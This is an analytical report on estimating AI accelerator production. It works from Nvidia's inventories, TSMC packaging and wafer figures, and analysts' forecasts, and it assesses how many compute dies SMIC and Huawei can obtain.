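Work in process is harder to convert into a number of accelerators because its units vary widely in value. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's prices, a pair of Blackwell dies costs $920 and a finished Blackwell averages about $7,500, assuming four B300s for every B200. Accelerators account for about $6.6 billion of the work in process, at the middle of Epoch AI's range for their share of inventory. The table shows how many accelerators the work in process represents at the low, middle and high shares in that range, if every packaged unit is close to finished.

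| Share of units already in packaging | Units in packaging | Units with dies only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 800,000 | 650,000 | 1,450,000 |
| 70% | 840,000 | 360,000 | 1,190,000 |
| 82% | 860,000 | 190,000 | 1,050,000 |

The number of units in packaging barely changes, because those units account for nearly all of the dollar value. The number of unpackaged dies more than triples from the bottom row to the top. Inventory is therefore better evidence of how much packaging and memory Nvidia has used than of how many logic wafers it has used.

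Most Blackwells ship on boards that carry one Nvidia CPU for every two accelerators, so some of the cost of finished goods is for CPUs. Dividing that cost by the cost of an accelerator alone would overcount the accelerators. Nvidia's fiscal year also ended almost four weeks after the calendar year, so Epoch AI may count some parts from January 2026 as 2025 production.

The method works less well for the other designers. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that accelerators made up between 15% and 70% of it, or $375 million to $1.75 billion. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold their unfinished chips, so the two companies' balance sheets can't be used to estimate them. Epoch AI instead projects both companies' production from earlier trends or, for Google, from Broadcom's revenue forecast.

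### The H20 write-down

An export rule gave analysts an unusual chance to check the conversion from dollars to chips. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20 to China, leaving Nvidia with chips it couldn't sell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, with $1.9 billion for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for orders it had already placed with suppliers.

Epoch AI divides the $1.9 billion by its estimate of what an H20 cost to make and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025) cites unnamed sources who gave the same range for Nvidia's stock. If each chip had cost $4,000, the write-down would have covered only 475,000. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by Epoch AI's cost would have given 1.4 million to 1.7 million chips, more than twice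 the reported stock.

The match is good evidence for Epoch AI's cost estimates, and Epoch AI uses the same method for other chips. It isn't conclusive, because the $1.9 billion may include unfinished chips and the sources may have known only a rough total. The sources' figure also appeared two months after Nvidia announced the charge, so someone could have calculated it from the same number.

A count based on sales would miss all of these chips, which amounted to nearly two quarters' worth of H20 sales. Epoch AI adds them back to production and assumes that Nvidia finished more than half of them in February and March 2025. Chips that are written down and later sold could be counted twice. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, an accelerator for China, then reversed $360 million of that after it obtained licenses and sold some. Epoch AI had already counted these chips as production, so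 it leaves the later sales out of its estimate.

### The unsold H200s

At the end of 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Around 100,000 of them were GH200s, which combine the accelerator with a CPU. At 27 packages per wafer and a 97% yield, these chips would have used about 27,000 CoWoS wafers, or 7% of Nvidia's total for the year, along with about 100 million gigabytes of memory. The chips brought in no revenue in 2025, so an accurate production count for that year would be 700,000 higher than an accurate sales count.

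The balance sheet is consistent with a stock of this size. At the $3,480 unit cost Epoch AI uses, 700,000 H200s account for $2.4 billion of the $8.8 billion in finished goods. That leaves room for other products but rules out a much larger stock of H200s. Epoch AI subtracts the $2.4 billion before converting the rest into a number of Blackwells. Otherwise it would count the H200s a second time, as a smaller number of Blackwells.

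The H200s are also an exception to Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia sells its finished chips within about a quarter. Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia completed 45% of the H200s in the third quarter of 2025 and 37% in the first half of the year.

It is unclear what happened to them afterward. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but Nvidia's ability to deliver them depended on export rules. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the same assumption in the November forecast. Whenever Nvidia sells the chips, to Chinese customers or others, they will count toward that year's sales but not its production.

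### Logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

Epoch AI estimates the number of 3-nanometer wafers TSMC makes by dividing the revenue from them by a price of $20,000 per wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. The table compares its results for 2025 with wafer counts from SemiAnalysis. The last column shows TSMC's revenue divided by SemiAnalysis's count.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
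|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's counts are higher in every quarter, and the gap for the whole year is 8%, or about 93,000 wafers. This suggests that the fixed price it uses is too low. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single price is a simplification, since TSMC sells several versions of the 3-nanometer process and charges customers different prices.

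Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 7.4% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers in 2025. An 8% error in the total could be as large as Nvidia's use, so an analyst couldn't find that use by subtracting everyone else's from the total.

The total is also not very useful as an upper limit. Blackwell's 4-nanometer process belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometer family, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC sold about 2.2 million wafers of that family in 2025. At 37 good dies per wafer and a 95% packaging yield, Huang's three million Blackwells would have needed about 170,000 wafers, while all 2.2 million wafers would have been enough for 38 million Blackwells.

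## How large are the errors, and why do global estimates disagree?

An estimate from packaging data multiplies four uncertain numbers: TSMC's wafers, the customer's share of them, packages per wafer and yield. Suppose that each of the first three is uncertain by 10% and the yield by 5%. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

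√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.18, or 18%

If all four inputs are too high by those amounts, the errors multiply instead:

1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.40

The estimate is then 40% too high, so a published figure of 6 million accelerators would correspond to a true figure of 4.3 million. If the percentages are standard deviations and the four inputs are independent, all four would be too high by at least one standard deviation only about once in 1,600 estimates. This happens more often in practice because the inputs' errors can have a common cause.

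Halving the uncertainty in packages per wafer would reduce the first formula's combined error from 18% to 16%, while learning the exact yield would reduce it only to 17%.

Capacity and customer share should come from the same source, because a share depends on the total used to calculate it. Chan and colleagues assigned Nvidia 875,000 of 1.479 million wafers in 2026, or 59%, but their total includes wafers packaged outside TSMC. Applying 59% to the 1.2 million wafers that TSMC alone could process would give Nvidia about 710,000, which is 19% below their estimate.

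### What a Monte Carlo range covers

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input from a range it has chosen. It then publishes the median and the range that contains the central 90% of results. For the four-input example above, that range would extend about 30% in each direction.

The ranges cover uncertainty in prices, die sizes, yields, packages per wafer and the makeup of inventories. Many of these inputs are judgments. For example, Epoch AI widened its range for the price of a B200 in a rack system from $35,000–$40,000 to $33,000–$42,000, and called the widening "somewhat unprincipled". A 90% range built from such inputs reflects Epoch AI's confidence, and nobody has yet checked how often the true values fall inside it.

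The simulation can't account for errors in the structure of the model. Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS capacity grows linearly between year-ends, and it leaves out the parts that Google's and Amazon's suppliers hold in stock. It expects this omission to make its figures for both companies too low. The Trainium2 overcount was also a structural error. Epoch AI had inferred the total from Amazon's Project Rainier data centers, and every random draw started from that inference, so more draws would not have helped.

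Adding up ranges can also misstate the uncertainty in a total. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 232,000–399,000 TPU v7s and 29,000–229,000 v6es. It gives a total of 261,000–628,000, which it gets by adding the two low ends and the two high ends. That would be right if both counts were always too high or too low together. If the errors were independent, the range would be only about 311,000–571,000. The correct range depends on what causes the errors, because an error in Google's total spending moves both counts the same way, while an error in the product mix moves them in opposite directions.

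### Errors that estimates share

Averaging several estimates reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each estimate has a 15% error of its own and a 10% error that all of them share. A single estimate is then uncertain by 18%, the average of four by 12.5%, and the average of a hundred by just over 10%.

Estimates can share errors most simply by relying on the same source. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures mainly from SemiWiki, then checks its results against SemiWiki's figures for each customer's share. The results agree well, with shares of 8.6% and 8% for AMD and 13% in both for Google. This agreement is some evidence that Epoch AI has the proportions right, but little evidence that the capacity figure is right.

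Old capacity figures cause errors that are harder to see, because a total can look right when its parts are wrong. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about a third less than equipment makers expected a year later. Yet it forecast 1.313 million wafers for the whole industry in 2026, almost the same as UBS's later demand estimate of 1.307 million. A steady ramp from 70,000 to 88,000 wafers a month would give TSMC 948,000 for the year, so DIGITIMES must have expected about 365,000 from other firms.

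Updating the capacity figure alone can introduce a new error. Mizuho raised its forecasts for TSMC in mid-2026 because of demand for server CPUs, according to TechNews 科技新報. An analyst who adopted the higher capacity but kept an older estimate of the share going to accelerators would count some of those CPUs as accelerators.

Forecasters have also shared a mistaken view of the product mix. They expected Nvidia to move to Rubin much faster than it did.

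| Forecast for Nvidia in 2026 | CoWoS wafers | Accelerators | Of which Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | not given | 7.5 million | 5.7 million |
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | 595,000 | 5.4 million | 2.4 million |
| UBS, 2025 | 678,000 | 7.4 million | not given |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | 875,000 | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| KeyBanc | 650,000 | not given | 1.5 million |

The JPMorgan forecast comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025), and the earlier Morgan Stanley forecast from SemiMedia. UBS's figures come from Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. KeyBanc's come from *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, published by the investor news feed Rallies, which attributes the cut from two million Rubins to HBM4 delays.

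TrendForce (2026) lowered its estimate of Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 high-end shipments from 29% to 22%, and put Blackwell's share at over 70% and Hopper's at 7%. With Morgan Stanley's figures for packages per wafer, that mix averages 12.4 accelerators per wafer, while JPMorgan's mix of three Rubins for every Blackwell averages 8.9. The same number of wafers therefore supports 39% more accelerators under TrendForce's mix, a larger difference than the 18% from the four independent errors.

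### Why annual totals are firmer

If Epoch AI assigns a batch of wafers to the first quarter when TSMC packaged it in the second, both quarterly totals are wrong but the annual total is unaffected. Timing errors can change the annual total only for batches packaged near the start or end of the year.

The quarterly errors can still matter a great deal. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second, which looks like a shortage easing. If its capacity grew steadily, TSMC could process about 125,000 wafers in the first quarter and 149,000 in the second. Counting 10,000 of the first-quarter wafers in the second quarter instead would change the shares to 91% and 90%, which would remove the apparent easing but leave the annual share at 87%.

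An error of that size is quite possible. The H20s that Nvidia could not sell used about 25,000 wafers, and Epoch AI had to guess which months Nvidia finished the chips in. Epoch AI calls its CoWoS result for that quarter fragile.

### What the residual means

Epoch AI uses the label "Other" for supply that it doesn't assign to the four designers. It includes other companies' chips, unused capacity, parts in suppliers' stocks and errors in the model, so it doesn't measure spare capacity.

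The residual, meaning the supply left after subtracting the four designers' use, is much less certain than the numbers used to calculate it. Of about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, the four designers used 87%, or roughly 560,000, which leaves 85,000. If the true supply was 5% smaller, the residual would fall to about 53,000. If the designers also used 5% more than Epoch AI estimates, it would fall to 25,000, about 70% below the original figure.

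A sudden change in the residual can still be informative if other evidence explains it. In the last quarter of 2024, the residual, labeled "Other", reached $2.65 billion, more than a third of the HBM market. US controls on HBM exports to China were about to take effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, about half to two-thirds of the residual. The residual fell to about $940 million in the next quarter.

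The 16-gigabyte stack size is an assumption based on the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Even so, Chinese stockpiling explains the size and the timing better than a modeling error would.

### The 2025 estimates side by side

Published estimates for 2025 are close for most designers.

| Designer and measure | Epoch AI | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers | 377,000 | KeyBanc about 370,000; Morgan Stanley 425,000; UBS about 485,000 |
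| AMD, CoWoS wafers | 55,000 | JPMorgan 52,000; Morgan Stanley 60,000 |
| Google, CoWoS wafers | 81,000 | Global Semi Research 80,000; for all of Broadcom, Morgan Stanley 85,000 and JPMorgan 96,000 |
| Amazon, CoWoS wafers | about 47,000 | Morgan Stanley 65,000 |
| Nvidia, share of HBM by value | 69% | TrendForce 68% |
| AMD, share of HBM by value | 7% | TrendForce 10% |
| Google, share of HBM by value | 8% | TrendForce 9% |
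| Amazon, share of HBM by value | 6% | TrendForce 8% |

The KeyBanc and UBS figures for 2025 are calculated from their 2026 forecasts and growth rates. KeyBanc forecasts 650,000 wafers in 2026, up 76%, and UBS forecasts 678,000, up almost 40%. The 2026 forecasts are 4% apart, so most of the difference in growth comes from disagreement about 2025, a year that was nearly over or already past. UBS's 2025 figure looks too high, because adding Epoch AI's figures for the other three designers gives a total of 668,000 wafers, more than TSMC could have processed that year if its capacity grew steadily. However, outside firms packaged some of Nvidia's chips.

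Epoch AI's figure of 47,000 wafers for Amazon is also calculated, by subtracting the other three designers' wafers from the four-company total. TSMC packaged about 1.2 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's timing. That would be about 26 chips per wafer using Epoch AI's wafer figure, or 18 to 19 using Morgan Stanley's 65,000. Morgan Stanley assumes 17 chips per wafer for Trainium3, so the two sources may agree on the number of chips and disagree about the size of the interposer.

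Morgan Stanley's and Epoch AI's totals for Nvidia differ by 13%, but the two seem to disagree more about which chips the wafers carried. The bank lists 390,000 wafers of CoWoS-L at TSMC and 35,000 wafers of other variants at Amkor. Only 20,000 of the Amkor wafers are CoWoS-S, the variant used for Hoppers. Those wafers are enough for 540,000 chips, fewer than the 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock at the end of the year, not counting any it made and sold. Either the bank's estimate of Hopper wafers is too low or Nvidia had packaged many of those H200s before 2025.

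These figures may not be fully independent. The banks may interview the same suppliers, and modelers who have seen the banks' figures are likely to look harder for mistakes when their own results don't match. The comparison between Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley is probably the most useful, because Epoch AI starts from revenue and Morgan Stanley starts from interviews with suppliers. JPMorgan has not published its method, so its agreement with Epoch AI on AMD is harder to interpret.

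TrendForce and Epoch AI closely agree on Nvidia's share of HBM, but TrendForce leaves 5% of the market for all other buyers and Epoch AI leaves 10%. In a $35 billion market, that is $1.75 billion or $3.5 billion. An estimate of how much memory went to China based on this residual would be twice as large using Epoch AI's shares.

### Nvidia in 2026

Morgan Stanley's latest forecast is that Nvidia will get 780,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. Based on memory supply, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators that year. At the 13.2 accelerators per wafer in Morgan Stanley's May table, 780,000 wafers would be enough for 10.3 million, 75% more than Epoch AI's figure, though a few corrections remove most of that gap.

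The largest correction is for wafers that don't carry accelerators. Ifeng's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that Nvidia will use 910,000 CoWoS-L wafers in 2027, an increase of 40%. (The article calls them chips, but the number makes sense only as wafers.) That implies 650,000 in 2026, the same as the bank's May forecast, which assigned 390,000 to B300s and 260,000 to Rubins. The bank's cut from 875,000 to 780,000 therefore seems to have come entirely from other products.

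This leaves 130,000 wafers for Vera CPUs, network switches and any new H200s. In May the bank had assigned 150,000 to CPUs, switches and CPX, and another 75,000 to H200s. The calculation below assumes Nvidia makes no new H200s. This is plausible because Hopper's 7% share in TrendForce's forecast would be about half a million chips, which Nvidia could supply from stock.

The second correction is for timing. *Taiwan Computex preview* (Chan, Yen and colleagues) puts TSMC's capacity at 32,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024, 70,000 a year later and 120,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily between those dates, the twelve months ending eight weeks before the end of 2026 have 8% fewer wafers than the calendar year.

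| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's forecast | | 780,000 wafers |
| Remove CPUs and switches | 130,000 wafers | 650,000 wafers |
| Allow for the eight-week lag | 8% fewer | 598,000 wafers |
| Allow for failed packages | 95% yield | 568,000 wafers' worth of good packages |
| Convert to accelerators | 11.6 per wafer | 6.6 million accelerators |
| Epoch AI's estimate | | 5.9 million accelerators |

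The remaining gap is 12%, smaller than the error that either method could easily have. (It is 18% if the bank's packages per wafer already allow for yield.) Three changes could each close it:

- A wafer holds 12 B300s instead of 14. The average falls to 10.4 per wafer and the total to 5.9 million. Twelve is also what the area approximation gives for a B200-sized interposer, though an aligned grid fits 16.
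- Rubins take 60% of the CoWoS-L wafers instead of 40%. They would then make up nearly half of Nvidia's accelerators.
- Nvidia gets 58% of the world's HBM instead of the 52% that Epoch AI assumes. This would raise Epoch AI's estimate to 6.6 million.

The Rubin explanation is the least likely, because forecasters have been lowering their Rubin counts. The memory explanation looks best. Nvidia had 69% of the HBM market by value in 2025, and its chips account for 61% of the memory in Morgan Stanley's 2026 table.

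Rubin's late start also narrows the gap. In May, Nvidia confirmed that Rubin would launch in the third quarter, with volume rising in the fourth and larger numbers in early 2027 (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*). If TSMC's packaging of Rubins rose steadily from zero at the start of May to the end of December, about 41% of the year's Rubin wafers would enter packaging in the last eight weeks and become accelerators only in 2027. With that lag for Rubin and steady Blackwell production, the estimate is 6.4 million accelerators instead of 6.6 million.

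Nvidia's revenue can be used as a rough check. Its data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. If the July quarter was midway between the two and the January quarter only matches October's, the year's total is about $382 billion. Roughly 80% of that, or $306 billion, would be for computing rather than networking. That is an average of $52,000 per accelerator if there were 5.9 million of them, or $46,000 if there were 6.6 million.

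Both averages are believable, since Epoch AI's range for a B300 is $38,000 to $49,000 and Rubins probably cost more. The 9.6 million accelerators in Morgan Stanley's May table would average only $32,000, which seems too low because the average would be about $35,000 even if two million were H200s at $22,000 and the rest cost $38,000 each. The later data therefore suggest a total closer to Epoch AI's than to the bank's May count, but they can't show whether it is 5.9 million or 6.6 million.

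### Judging a new estimate

A reader can test most new estimates in a few minutes:

1. Find the original source and its date. Count every report that repeats it as the same estimate.
2. Check what the number measures: capacity, bookings, production or sales, for which months, and in packages or dies.
3. Divide accelerators by wafers. For Nvidia in 2026, an average above 14 requires a lot of H200s, and one below 8 suggests that the wafer total includes CPUs and switches.
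4. Multiply accelerators by gigabytes per accelerator and compare the result with the year's HBM supply. Then divide the seller's computing revenue by the number of accelerators sold and see whether the price is realistic.
5. Recalculate with the least certain input at each end of its range. If the conclusion changes, the estimate can't support it.
6. Before treating a second estimate as confirmation, look for a capacity figure, price or product mix that both estimates use.

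## How many compute dies can Chinese accelerator makers obtain?

US export controls have largely cut Chinese accelerator designers off from TSMC, so most of their new compute dies have to come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Analysts estimate how many accelerators those dies can support by multiplying:

accelerators = advanced wafers × share used for accelerators × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

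Huawei's Ascend 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from early 2025 by the think tank CSIS, estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 of these dies, that the die yield is 20%, and that 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. The approximation used earlier for interposers gives 77 dies per wafer. At 77 per wafer, 10,000 wafers hold 770,000 dies, of which 154,000 work. Those make 77,000 pairs and, after packaging losses, about 58,000 finished accelerators, or just under six per wafer. A TSMC wafer yields nearly 18 B200s, assuming the earlier die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 95%.

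This is an upper limit, and China's supply of high-bandwidth memory may set a lower one.

### SMIC's advanced wafers

SMIC's published capacity combines old and new processes. TrendForce gives it as 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers per month in the second quarter of 2026. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 490,000 of the larger wafers per month. Only a small part of that capacity is for advanced chips.

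*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below as 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report from February that put output for all of China at fewer than 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. A year earlier, CSIS had put SMIC at 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025. If the Nikkei figure is right, SMIC missed that target by more than half.

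The sources may disagree partly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, while Nikkei's figure is for output. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a UBS note that gives 30,000 to 50,000 for "advanced" factories in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. Tom's Hardware takes these as total capacity and thinks they include 22- and 28-nanometer chips. But UBS calls them "capacity expansion", so they may be the amounts added each year. That would fit better with the 150,000 to 160,000 that UBS says China is aiming for by the end of 2027.

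Counting lithography machines would overestimate SMIC's capacity. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough lithography machines in late 2024 for 85,000 wafers per month across two Shanghai plants, but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It then obtained some of these tools from other Chinese companies, including a Huawei factory in Dongguan, so adding those companies' planned capacity to SMIC's could count the same tools twice. The shortage seems to have continued. Tom's Hardware quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying that some equipment the company had bought might not form production lines in 2026 because supporting equipment was missing.

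Other factories could add to the total. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites a Financial Times report on three plants intended to supply Huawei, one due to start production by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. At full production, they could exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines at the time. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs them, but Huawei denies planning its own factory. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, would add less. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* projects that it will produce several thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026.

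JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. If SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 20,000 wafers per month at the start of 2025 to 45,000 at the end of that year, and then to 60,000 at the end of 2026, it could start 630,000 wafers in 2026 but only about 483,000 between May 2025 and April 2026. Using the calendar year would therefore overstate the supply by 30%.

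### Die area and defects

A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random:

die yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Kirin phone processor from Huawei, with an assumed yield of 70%. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%, and the 910C's 665 mm² die would have a yield of 18%.

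This is close to CSIS's 20%, but only because it assumes a 70% yield for phone processors. CSIS puts SMIC's yield for those processors at 50% to 70%, and 50% would imply a yield of only 3% for the 910C's die. The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty section. Even so, a modest error in the phone yield produces a very large error in the estimated accelerator yield.

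Huawei used smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm² each. The table compares the 950 with the 910C at two defect densities, chosen to give the 910C's dies yields of 20% and 40%.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 77 | 137 |
| Die yield, 0.24 defects per cm² | 20% | 38% |
| Accelerators per wafer, at 75% packaging yield | 5.8 | 19.5 |
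| Die yield, 0.14 defects per cm² | 40% | 58% |
| Accelerators per wafer, at 75% packaging yield | 11.6 | 29.8 |

At the higher defect density, one wafer provides enough compute silicon for 3.4 times as many 950s as 910Cs, although a 950 uses only 40% less of it. Slightly more than half of the gain comes from better yield, and the rest comes from fitting more dies on a wafer.

The real gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, the newest version of its 7-nanometer process. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects low yields for large dies on N+3, partly because the process is so new. If N+3 had twice as many defects as the older process, the 950's die yield would fall from 38% to about 14%, and each wafer would produce only about seven 950s.

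### Is the yield 20% or 40%?

The two most specific yield estimates for the 910C's dies date from early 2025 and rest on anonymous sources. That February, the Financial Times cited two people who put SMIC's yield at about 40%. CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong and that the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests the higher figure may include dies that work at reduced speed, for which Huawei has little demand.

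TSMC's yield was about 41.5% when Nvidia moved its accelerators to TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2020. SMIC is unlikely to have nearly matched that with worse inspection equipment, so 20% seems more plausible for early 2025. That figure may be too low for 2026, since yields usually improve with practice.

Yield deserves more attention here than in an estimate of TSMC's packaging, because a five-point error changes the result by about 5% when the yield is 95% but by 25% when it is 20%. Doubling the yield from 20% to 40% would raise output as much as doubling the number of wafers, without a new factory. Because the dies are large, this would take only a 43% reduction in defects.

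### Sharing SMIC's output

The share of wafers used for accelerators is at least as uncertain as the yield. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that it was fairly low, because SMIC's poor yields made small phone processors more profitable. In their baseline forecast, Ascends need at most 20,000 wafers per month, which they say would produce millions of dies per month. But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.5 million of the 910C's dies before losses. At a 20% yield, that many wafers per month would produce about 3.7 million good dies per year, so they presumably meant millions per year.

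They also say that SMIC could make over a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. If they mean a million per year, that would take 5,400 wafers per month at a 20% yield, or 12% of a monthly capacity of 45,000. At a 40% yield, it would take 6% of capacity. Their claim therefore requires a yield of at least about 27%.

Huawei's wafer needs give a rough check on the capacity figures for SMIC. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of the 950PR, the first version of the 950, in 2026. At the yields in the table's first case, this would take 3,200 wafers per month, or 6,400 if the die yield is half as good. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones. If SMIC made 50 million Kirin phone chips a year at a 70% yield, they would take another 13,500 wafers per month. Together, the two products would use 17,000 to 20,000 wafers per month, which is almost all of SMIC's output by Nikkei's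 count but less than half of the 45,000 figure.

The reported scarcity of SMIC's 7nm capacity fits the lower figure better. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Capacity could still be higher if yields are worse than assumed or if Huawei's server and network chips use many wafers.

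Huawei has the most influence over who gets the wafers and can limit its competitors' share, according to CSIS's industry sources. One competitor, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 3DTested. Goldman Sachs had expected 142,000 in 2025, somewhat more than the 127,673 units of all kinds in Cambricon's annual report. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own chips. Adding up these companies' plans would overstate China's output if several of them are counting on the same wafers.

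Competition for SMIC's own production lines may ease as other foundries adopt its processes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two newest 7-nanometer processes to Hua Hong. They name Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division as possible beneficiaries.

### The dies from TSMC

In addition to dies from SMIC, Huawei had a die bank, a stockpile of compute dies that TSMC made despite the export controls. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, say Huawei obtained them by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Sophgo denied involvement, and TSMC stopped supplying it, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

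Patel, Nishball and Xie put the total at 2.9 million dies. Getting from dollars to dies takes a wafer price and a yield:

good dies = spending ÷ price per wafer × dies per wafer × die yield

At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 3.85 million dies. A yield of 75% then gives 2.9 million working dies. At $8,000 per wafer, a yield of 60% would give the same number. At $13,000, nearly every die would have to work. The two published figures are therefore compatible at plausible prices, but the spending alone doesn't determine the number of dies.

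Other estimates are similar. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives about three million, with a combined computing power equal to roughly a million H100s. Some of these figures may come from the same source.

The number of accelerators these dies can make depends on the product. An Ascend 910B has one compute die, and a 910C has two of them. Three million dies could make three million 910Bs but only 1.5 million 910Cs, or 1.1 million if 75% survive packaging. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That split uses every die, so it doesn't allow for packaging losses. At CSIS's 75% survival rate, the number of 910Cs would fall to about 790,000.

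A Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, leaving enough for 200,000 other two-die accelerators. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* gives Bloomberg's figure for 2025 as up to one million dies. Both years' figures include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so an analyst shouldn't add the die bank to them or treat them as SMIC's output.

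The bank is a one-time supply. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use the last of it in 2026. The 950 uses smaller dies of a different design, so Huawei can't make 950s from the bank. Unless Huawei has found another way to buy from TSMC, a count of finished 950s is much better evidence of SMIC's output than a count of 910Cs.

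### What teardowns can prove

Laboratories have opened Huawei's Ascend chips to find out who made the dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analysis of a 910C. In October it reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

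This proves that Huawei used TSMC's dies in both products, but it only loosely limits SMIC's share. If SMIC had made the dies for 26% of all 910Cs, ten randomly chosen samples would still all contain TSMC dies about 5% of the time. With three samples, the chance would be about 5% even if SMIC's share were 63%. The samples also aren't random. They may come from a few early batches, which Huawei could have made from its bank of TSMC dies while SMIC was still increasing production.

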